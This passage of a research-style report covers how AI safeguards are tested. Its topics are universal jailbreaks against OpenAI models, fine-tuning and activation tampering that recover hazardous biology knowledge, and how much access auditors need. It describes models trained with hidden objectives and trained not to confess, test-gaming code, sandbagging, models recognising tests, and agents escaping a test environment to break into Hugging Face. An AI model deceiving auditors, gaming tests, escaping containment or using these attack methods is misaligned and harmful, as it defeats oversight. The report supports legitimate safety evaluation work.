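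These hours are useful for comparing systems but don't directly measure how long an outsider would need. AISI's testers are experts, and in some tests they have had inside resources that would shorten the work. Nobody has published a reliable way to convert their hours into those of an attacker without that expertise or those resources.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), a safety report, describes tests by AISI, which had the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, the monitor's reasoning and immediate feedback from the classifiers. The card calls this "extensive grey box access". AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round, often within hours, and the jailbreaks did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

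OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search for universal jailbreaks automatically, then tested the best one on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved normally. With the safeguards on, it initially solved 10.0% under the jailbreak, which fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. The 0% is a static result, because OpenAI had already seen this attack when it improved the defence. AISI expects further jailbreaks, and that is a better guide to how the new version would fare.

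In describing these tests, the card says that real attackers would lack the testers' resources, and it explains how OpenAI restricts or bans accounts. It reports the result with full access but does not estimate how many hours, flagged queries or accounts an outsider would need.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers its next flagship, has separate results for a fixed list of jailbreaks and for attackers that change their approach during a conversation. In the second test, the model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This standard is demanding because, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed 63% of the time. OpenAI ran both tests on the model without the classifiers and monitors that protect the public version, so an outsider should need more attempts than these results suggest.

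The fixed list has the same bias as test questions chosen because one model got them wrong. OpenAI made its prompts with attacking models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and it warns that the earlier models should be expected to score lower. Similar caution applies to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which reports that the new model refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the prompts came from the same source, part of the difference reflects how OpenAI chose them.

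The Astra card's section on safeguards is a public summary of a longer internal report. The company left out details that it evidently thought could help attackers. An outside researcher building an adaptive attack from the public version would have to discover the missing details by probing the system.

Among the 2026 studies, the one by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to giving numbers for both an attacker who knows nothing of the defence and one who knows its mechanism. It states a limit of ten attempts and also covers an attacker who can't query the target at all. The researchers could do this because they had copies of the defences and ran the agents on imitation websites, where no account could be banned.

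## Tests that change the model itself

Developers sometimes give government testers access to a version of a model without its safeguards. A tester who has the weights can make such a version by changing the weights or altering the model's internal activations, both of which are forms of model tampering.

### Hidden or absent

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and some researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, which they call unlearning. Either way, the model stops giving the answers, and a test that only sends questions can't easily show whether the knowledge is still there.

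Suppose the developer of the four-weight classifier wants it to stop recognising positives, and subtracts 10 from every score. If the input numbers lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible score was 2.5, so the label is now always negative. This only hides the ability, because the four weights are still there and a tester who undoes the subtraction gets the old classifier back. If the developer had removed the ability by setting the weights to zero, the label would also always be negative, but the tester would have to learn the weights again from labelled examples.

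Tests that change the model itself matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, retrain and run without filters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore says that testing before such a release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including further training.

Che and colleagues also recommend tampering tests for models that the public will use only through a chat window, because prompting alone can't establish the worst a model will do. Engineers design buildings to carry several times the expected load, and tampering similarly puts a model under more stress than its users can.

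### Ways of changing a model

Che and colleagues used six kinds of tampering, two of which change activations. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. A tester with inside access can add any numbers to those lists, so small gradient steps work as they do on pixels. The tester can also make the same kind of change at a later layer.

Another kind of test is pruning, which sets the least important 15% of the weights to zero. The other three are short fine-tuning attacks. One trains a small LoRA adapter on ordinary Wikipedia text. The other two train on biology papers, one using a LoRA adapter and the other changing all the weights.

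These attacks can take little compute. In the study's implementation, the shorter training attacks used 1 to 16 forward and backward passes, while GCG used at least 5,120 forward passes.

### Sixty-five models trained to forget

Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to suppress Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight snapshots from each method and added one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65 models. They ran the six tampering attacks and five input attacks on these models. They measured the knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores 0.25. Each attack had to work across all the questions, which made it harder to succeed by forcing one particular answer.

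The table shows the best snapshot for five of the methods. The last column is a score out of 1 for the quality of the model's ordinary conversation.

| Method | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| ELM (trains the model to answer as if it knew nothing of the subject) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
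| RR (diverts the activations that hazardous topics produce) | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| RMU (scrambles those activations) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| GradDiff (trains the model to do badly on hazardous text) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| TAR (trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

ELM's model does no better than guessing when it is only asked questions, but prompts recovered some of the knowledge and tampering recovered all of it. The other methods that left the model usable also lost more than 30 points of their apparent forgetting.

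TAR resisted the attacks, but the model it produced could barely hold a conversation. To compare methods, Che and colleagues subtract the loss in general ability from the reduction in hazardous knowledge, then divide by 0.45, the gap between the original model's hazardous-knowledge score and the score expected from guessing. ELM reduced hazardous knowledge by 0.46 and general ability by about 0.03, so it scores 0.95. TAR reduced them by 0.42 and 0.38, so it scores 0.09.

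Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning undid every usable method within 16 steps. A single step on 64 passages of harmless biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The paper's text gives a maximum of 16 steps and 128 examples for the attacks, but an appendix lists several with 25 to 50 steps and 400 examples. Some of the figures for the best tampering attack may therefore come from these longer runs, though this doesn't affect the single-step result.

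### Whether tampering predicts the success of prompts

Che and colleagues argue that tampering with a model can help predict how well input attacks will work, including ones nobody has invented yet. They tested this by treating the input attacks in their study as if they were unknown.

Models that regained more knowledge after gentler changes, namely altered activations, pruning and training on Wikipedia text, also tended to regain more under input attacks. The evidence is weaker than it would be from 65 independent models, because all 65 descend from one original and 64 are snapshots from eight unlearning methods. Che and colleagues accept that the usual significance tests don't apply.

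The correlation also weakened in harder tests. The UK AI Security Institute supplied a private input attack that the researchers who trained the models had not seen, and only the results of pruning and the Wikipedia training still correlated clearly with its success. Tampering results also poorly predicted how the models did on a different set of biology questions from the institute. In a separate experiment on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, tampering results showed no clear correlation with those of ordinary input attacks, although nine models are too few to settle much.

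Adding tampering results improved forecasts of the worst input attack, raising the fit from 0.77 to 0.83 when the forecast used four attacks, but it didn't reliably improve forecasts of the average input attack.

The other claim, that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate because it usually recovers at least as much as any prompt, has better support. The stronger of the two biology-training attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models, and the institute's private attack on 60. The paper's list of contributions is wrong that fine-tuning can "over-estimate a model's robustness", since the results show that it overestimates vulnerability.

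The caution has limits, however. On the refusal-trained models, fine-tuning generally did not exceed Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack. The estimate can also be very loose. RR resisted prompts better than RMU (0.28 against 0.34) but resisted tampering worse (0.66 against 0.57), so a tester who ranked the two by tampering would choose the one more vulnerable to prompts. If a usable model withstands serious tampering, that is good evidence that it would withstand prompts too, but if tampering succeeds, the tester still has to find out whether any prompt can reach the same knowledge.

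### TamperBench

Developers of defences against tampering often report that their models withstand thousands of training steps or more. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred. Much of the gap probably comes from how hard each tester tries, since a training attack that fails at one learning rate may work at another.

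In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by searching for the best settings for each attack. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, with 40 trials for each attack on each model, and scored the replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance and detail. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that limit, the search can produce a model that agrees to everything but knows very little. Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test, for example, fell from 59% to 18%.

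Even with the limit, the worst attack scored above 0.74 on every model. Training on harmless data also weakened refusals, so a user can remove safeguards by accident. Preliminary runs on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters gave scores of 0.86 and 0.93, so size didn't protect them.

Some models only seemed to resist tampering. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for a related model with 8 billion. The smaller model refused about as often, but its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. Defending Llama-3-8B with TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, and the resulting model refused far more often after tampering than the other defended models. Before any attack, however, it scored about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from not answering in the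 required format, but its score was still only 24% under more lenient grading.

Hossain and colleagues also tuned two defences against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. One cut the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, both defences left scores of at least 0.82 on every model, so testing with only the weak attack would have been misleading.

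TamperBench measures whether models keep refusing, and doesn't test models whose makers tried to remove the knowledge. The two safeguards fail differently because a model that refuses still has the knowledge, and an attacker only has to stop it from refusing.

### OpenAI's test before release

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers used the company's own training methods to make the model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise.

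In one study, researchers trained a model to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting its general ability. They also tried to make it more skilled by training it on biology problems with a web browser and on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

On one set of long biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's o3 model by one point on one of the company's biology tests and trailed it on the rest, though the two did about equally well on tests by the non-profit SecureBio. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser.

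Hacking ability improved little. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so training had no refusals to remove, and the browser rarely helped. Training produced a small gain on professional-level puzzles, within the margin of error. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, which hacking practice did not fix.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach the company's "High" level of danger in either field. For biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The conclusion rests on a failed attempt to reach "High", and Wallace and colleagues list reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they didn't try further pre-training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

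Few developers have followed this example. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before release. As of August 2026, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test.

### Teaching or revealing

If a model answers hazardous questions after further training, the training may have supplied the answers. Tampering would then measure how quickly the model learns rather than what it had retained.

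Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that training a model on some questions can improve its answers to others even when it has no lost knowledge to recover. They used Phi-1.5, which came out before the TOFU questions about invented authors were written, so it can't have known the answers. After they trained it on some of the questions, its accuracy on questions about different authors rose significantly. The questions evidently shared patterns that helped the model guess, so a tester could have mistaken the improvement for recovered knowledge.

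Input attacks can have the same problem. Feng and colleagues calculate that a string of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, while the answers to 55% of roughly 1,300 four-option questions need about 1,430. This shows only that the string has room for the answers. For firmer evidence, they trained a copy of a small model on the answers to WMDP-Bio and used the copy to build a prompt. The prompt raised the accuracy of the original model, which had not been trained on the answers, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

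Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already proposed a control, which works as follows:

1. Collect facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of various events in the twentieth century.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

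The retraining data contains none of the tested answers, so any that are recovered should already have been in the model. Deeb and Roger gave the original model the same retraining for comparison. The unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original's accuracy on facts that Llama 3 had learned during pre-training, for each of the three unlearning methods tested.

The researchers checked the control with invented people and random birth years. A model that had never seen any of these reached at most 31.2% accuracy after retraining, compared with 25% for guessing, so the retraining taught it very little. The test can also show that knowledge has been removed. When the researchers taught a model the birth years and then made it forget them, two of the three unlearning methods left less than 35% of the accuracy recoverable. In another experiment, they hid the birth years by teaching them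 to one half of the model's layers and unlearning them in the other half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

This is good evidence that current unlearning methods mostly hide what models learned in pre-training. The evidence is weaker for real facts than for invented ones, because researchers have to judge whether real facts are independent, and Feng and colleagues found that seemingly separate questions can be related. The method also can't test a skill such as programming, which doesn't divide into separate facts. And if each fact is hidden in a different place in the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the others.

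Che and colleagues did not test a model that had never learned the biology, but two of their results suggest that the attacks revealed knowledge the model still had rather than teaching it. One training step on harmless biology papers is unlikely to teach the answers to hundreds of hazardous questions. The best tampering attack also raised the original model's score only from 0.70 to 0.71, so the extra training seems to have added little knowledge, though a model that already knows a subject has less left to learn. The scores depend on the multiple-choice format. In one test by Feng and colleagues, an unlearned model given an optimised prompt scored 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but 26.3% when they checked the answer the model wrote.

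A tester can also look at how the weights change. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined small models that recovered an erased concept after training on unrelated material. The recovery moved the weights almost exactly back along the path of the erasure, which suggests that the erasure had hidden the concept and the training uncovered it.

Speed of recovery is a less reliable clue, because a model can sometimes learn an absent ability as quickly as it recovers a hidden one. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. A model multiplies its input, either 1 or −1, by a single weight, and the correct output is the input itself. If the weight is 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. One training step of the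 right size moves the weight to 1, and the model is then always correct.

Rosati and colleagues also found that rescaling a language model's weights can change how fast it learns without changing its outputs. The method is to multiply one set of weights in the attention layers by a number and divide another set by the same number. They tried it on two models with 6.9 billion parameters, one of which was trained on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. After 293 training steps, the filtered model had 58.5% accuracy on the attacker's training questions, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered one. Rescaling the filtered model raised its accuracy to 69.3%. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no protection against tampering. Their results on new questions support this less strongly. Rescaling raised the filtered model's accuracy on those from 45.3% to 54.0%, still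 below the unfiltered model's 60.0%, although with only three runs the remaining gap could be chance.

A malicious user benefits just as much from an ability that training adds as from one it uncovers. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights therefore needs to know how much more that user could do with this model than with those already available, which requires giving the older models the same training. Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to do this and compared their altered gpt-oss with rival models that had no such training, so they probably overstated how much the release would add.

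## How much access helps an auditor

An auditor is an outside tester who has to judge a whole system, for example by checking whether a hiring tool favours men or whether a chatbot would help someone make a weapon. OpenAI could retrain gpt-oss however it liked, but an auditor has only the access that the developer allows or the law requires. An attacker needs to find only one failure, while an auditor may also have to measure how common a failure is, find its cause or check a developer's claim about it.

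### Two papers on black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too little for a rigorous audit, partly because access to the weights allows stronger attacks and further training. They also argue that a system's answers give an auditor limited information. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an auditor who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request. If a filter blocked it, anyone who gets past the filter may reach an unprotected model. The results also depend on which questions the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a language model to explain a decision doesn't help much, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the decision.

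One example is a model that adjusts its answers to please the user. An auditor who can only query the model may catch it doing this in particular conversations, but an auditor who finds no flattery has learned only about those conversations. An auditor with access to the model's activations can train a classifier on them to tell whether the user said they were conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model apparently lacks the information it would need for political flattery. This is stronger evidence than a set of conversations without flattery, although a classifier, like an attack, may fail only because it is weak. A successful classifier proves little, since a model could register a user's politics without pandering to them.

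Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, ask what minimum access an auditor should get. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the design of the untrained model and the trained model. They conclude that only the trained model gives firm evidence about the system people will use, because the same data, procedure or design can produce very different models.

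Other materials, such as the training objective, can still raise useful questions. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking system gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which spread more emotional content. Facebook didn't notice the problem until 2019. An auditor who had seen the training objective might have asked about the weighting earlier, but couldn't have worked out from the objective alone what users would see.

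Black-box access is the weakest form of access to the trained model, and Cen and Alur think every auditor should have it. It reveals little about trade secrets, and it lets the auditor test situations that have not happened yet. The same audit works after the developer changes the model's architecture, so one standard procedure can cover many companies. They also say that software is easier to audit than people, because employees who know an auditor is watching their hiring decisions can hide their preferences, while an AI system's answers are "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in practice.

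Black-box tests may not show how a model behaves in real use. The developer usually runs the interface that the auditor queries, and could send back something other than the model's real answer. Some language models also seem to recognise tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that they were being tested more often than the company's other recent models did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

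The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is sometimes insufficient, since it can't reveal a developer's intentions, which matter in much of US law. They propose deciding on further access by treating the audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The parties start from a presumption, such as that the system complies with the law, and whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. They agree on how much evidence would overturn it and what error rate they will tolerate, and can then work out what access would supply that evidence.

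The remaining disagreement is about priorities. Cen and Alur want audits that are cheap enough to repeat across many systems, and say that access to everything behind a model is often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have deeper access whenever an audit needs to be thorough, with safeguards against leaks. Both groups argue mainly from principle and earlier research. Other researchers have since planted flaws in models and counted how often auditors find them.

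### A planted objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what the designers wanted. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, report that three of the four teams succeeded. The team that failed had only the public interface, while successful auditors had the weights and the training data, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

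The game can't separate the effect of having the model's weights from the effect of having its training data, although it is often cited as evidence for white-box access. A team with the weights can read and alter the model's activations, but a team with the training data might find the objective just by searching documents. Separating the two effects would take one team with only the weights and another with only the data, preferably several of each because teams also differ in skill.

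### AuditBench

Human teams are scarce, and a team that has learned a model's hidden behaviour can't be tested on that model again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which made 56 models.

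The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any described the hidden behaviour. The agent had 16 tries at each model with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the target continues a plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
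| User sampling: the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the agent fixes the first words of the reply | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper to write prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering: the tool alters activations to make replies more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need access only to the system's inputs and outputs, though an ordinary chat window doesn't offer them. They worked because a helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat. When the agent had to run text completion itself, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of its runs.

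The five white-box tools read or altered the target's activations. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training, the tools made almost no difference. With the stronger training, they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat.

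Sheshadri and colleagues found that evidence from tools often didn't help the agent. Some of it was misleading. Under honesty steering, for example, models often claimed to have faults they didn't, and the agent followed these false leads. In other cases the evidence was accurate but the agent didn't see what it meant. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code meant only to pass the tests. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features people can interpret, correctly pointed to programming problems and their formats, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

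White-box tools helped in some cases. One set of models had been trained on documents to oppose AI regulation, and had received the weaker training against confession. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, and 14 with activation oracles, which describe activations in words. But prefilling with the helper model did slightly better, with 15.

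These results are good evidence that reading activations does not automatically make an auditor better, but weaker evidence about how much access to the weights can help. Haiku is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the tools. Three of the white-box tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, which may reveal little about behaviours that appear only in special situations. None of the tools retrained the target or searched its training data.

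The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Models whose bad behaviour arose by accident during ordinary training might be harder still, because narrow training like this seems to leave traces that are easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a separate auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

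### Trading access for queries and computing power

A developer that refuses to share its model's internals might still offer an auditor more queries. Goyal and colleagues measured how much that would help. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied how far into the target the probe had access, how many queries it had, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power.

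| Task | More access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring how differently a classifier treats two groups (average error) | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Catching swapped answers (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 per model | Rarely helps |
| Detecting a language model's lies (same scale) | Rises by 0.13 with the last hidden layer, then by at most 0.01 per layer | Rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Rises by at most 0.035 |

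In the first task, the probe had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The classifier's answers already contain this information, so the precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of answers. Suppose a hiring tool accepts 60% of men and 50% of women. An auditor who tries 50 applications from each group gets an estimate with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, as large as the gap. With 5,000 from each group, the standard error is about one point. Seeing the tool's internal numbers hardly improves these estimates.

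In the second task, the auditor sends one input, and the developer cheats by returning the model's real response to a different input, chosen to have the opposite label. A dishonest developer could do this to make a biased system look fair. With only the label, the probe did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. In the four-weight classifier, suppose the auditor sends (0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2), which should score 0.7, and the developer secretly runs (0, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2), which scores −0.7. The negative label alone doesn't reveal the swap. But an auditor who can see how much each number added to the score will notice that the first number added nothing, although it added something in every earlier test where it wasn't zero.

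Goyal and colleagues found that the hidden layer closest to the input added useful evidence even when the probe already had access to the later layers, presumably because that layer keeps details of the input that later layers discard. The cheating developer in their setup passed on the other input's internal values unaltered. A more determined developer could invent those values too, though making many layers consistent with one another would be harder than changing a label.

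This result is directly relevant to the claim that black-box answers are sure to be faithful, and Cen co-wrote both papers. An auditor who can't trust the developer needs to either see some of the internals or query the system without the developer knowing who is asking.

The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Some prompts instructed the model to deceive, and the probe had to tell lies from honest replies. With access to one hidden layer, the probe scored 0.92 using only 100 transcripts, compared with 0.90 using 3,000 transcripts without that layer. With the layer and 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98. The benefit of access varied by model, because the text of the replies alone gave a score of 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule about access that suits one model may be wrong for another.

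These scores are for the type of lie the probe was trained on. With full access and the most data, the probe averaged 0.99 on that type but 0.67 on new types, such as a model falsely denying that it knew an answer. In one new setting, it did no better than guessing on two of the models. More training data often made results on new types worse, and sometimes more access did too. The probe may partly have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which other lies don't have. An auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of lie to expect, so the lower figure is more realistic.

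How well extra queries replace internal access therefore depends on the question. They are a good substitute in measuring unfairness and a partial one in detecting familiar lies, but they don't help catch the swapped answers if the auditor sees only labels. The exact figures are less reliable than this pattern. Two of the tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and for those tasks the researchers trained the probes on more than 1,000 models whose correct answers they knew. Few auditors have such a set of models. Better methods might also get more out of the same resources.

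### An audit by queries alone

In a more realistic test of black-box auditing, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke. They used records from a trial of more than 19,000 patients. They then made three flawed copies of each model, adding one of these flaws to each copy:

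- The model underestimates the risk for a group of patients, such as those above a certain age with a particular symptom.
- It reverses a known risk factor, for example by treating old age as protective.
- Its predicted risk jumps suddenly at an arbitrary point, such as a particular blood pressure.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each, without knowing which had flaws. It could run calculations and get predictions for any patient it invented, but could not see inside the models. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

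Astra also reported many other problems, averaging 10 per run on flawed models and 17 on clean ones, so a long list did not indicate a bad model. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test they had fixed in advance. Most of those described real features of the model that were too small to pass, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. The order of the list was more useful than its length, since the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. On clean models, however, the top problem passed the test in only 6 of 24 runs.

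Queries were enough here partly because the models were small. Each had 25 inputs, and Astra could ask for thousands of predictions at once to compare imaginary patients who differed in one respect. Nobody can cover a language model's possible inputs this way. The flaws were also large, and most multiplied or divided a patient's odds by 2.7 or more. The prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, which helps an auditor in the way that knowing how a defence works helps an attacker. A program that Liu and Yang wrote to search for exactly those kinds found all 24 flaws.

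Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights of two neural networks. The formulas it wrote to imitate the networks then fitted slightly better, explaining 95.1% of the variation in the predictions instead of 94.7%. Neither network had a planted flaw, so the result doesn't show whether the weights would help an auditor find one. With so few flaws missed, there was also hardly any room for improvement.

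### What auditors get in practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the term exactly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches them to the standards the code mentions. Each level includes everything in the one above it in the table.

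| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the code | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training or filters, and the model's written reasoning | Topics left out of the training data, the system prompt, how well the safeguards perform | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Token probabilities, filter responses, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Details of the developer's own evaluation methods | State of the art | Large jumps in ability |
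| AL3 | Activations, gradients and full access to the filters | Full internal reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data | More innovative | Cases where the release depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues call the lowest level black-box, but it gives far more access than the public has. They also treat time as part of access. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The levels are Charnock and colleagues' reading of the code, which they acknowledge is open to interpretation.

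Charnock and colleagues doubt that one form of access can replace another. For example, a hidden trigger in a model may be very hard to find through queries, even for an evaluator who has all the documents. They accept that token probabilities can partly make up for a short test, because the evaluator gets more information from each query. This fits Goyal and colleagues' finding that the value of a substitute depended on the task.

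Developers have three main reasons for refusing deeper access. The first is secrecy, since token probabilities can reveal a model's size, as Carlini and colleagues showed, and an evaluator who works for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. The second is security. A leaked list of a filter's weaknesses would help attackers, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse a version of the model that never refuses. The third is staff time, because somebody has to set up and supervise the access. Long tests can also delay a release, and the model may change so much during testing that the public gets a different version from the one tested.

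Casper and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks. A developer could keep the weights on its own servers, run the auditor's code there and return only the results. Auditors could write their tests on a mock model first. Where that isn't flexible enough, they could work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely handle confidential records under contract. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire one another's staff.

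Giving auditors inside access while keeping the weights secret is technically difficult, because some calculations reveal enough for an outsider to reconstruct the weights. The developer therefore needs a way to object to particular requests, and someone has to settle disputes. On-site work and contracts are easier to arrange, but they give the developer some control over the audit.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) illustrates this control. The company gives some outside testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and the models' written reasoning. In return, the testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI says the review covers confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that no payment depends on the results. But its sample contract counts the outputs of unreleased models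 as confidential, so a tester who finds a serious problem before release needs permission to publish it.

A lack of computing infrastructure or expertise can limit an auditor more than a lack of access. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outside experts to review its adversarial fine-tuning rather than repeat it, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to do so. The experts' comments changed the final procedure.

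Outside investigators can have even less freedom after something goes wrong. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

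*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also found that access depends on the developer's discretion, and that outsiders rarely see a model's internals, source code or training data. Governments have some influence over access too. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access beforehand, although American organisations had reportedly tested it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without the institute's pre-release tests. Anthropic did not confirm a reason.

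ITPro's later report, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, suggests an explanation for the decision about Mythos 5.1. It cites Politico's account that the White House asked both companies not to share their next models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. That request concerned Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so it doesn't directly explain the Mythos decision. However, AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received Mythos 5.1.

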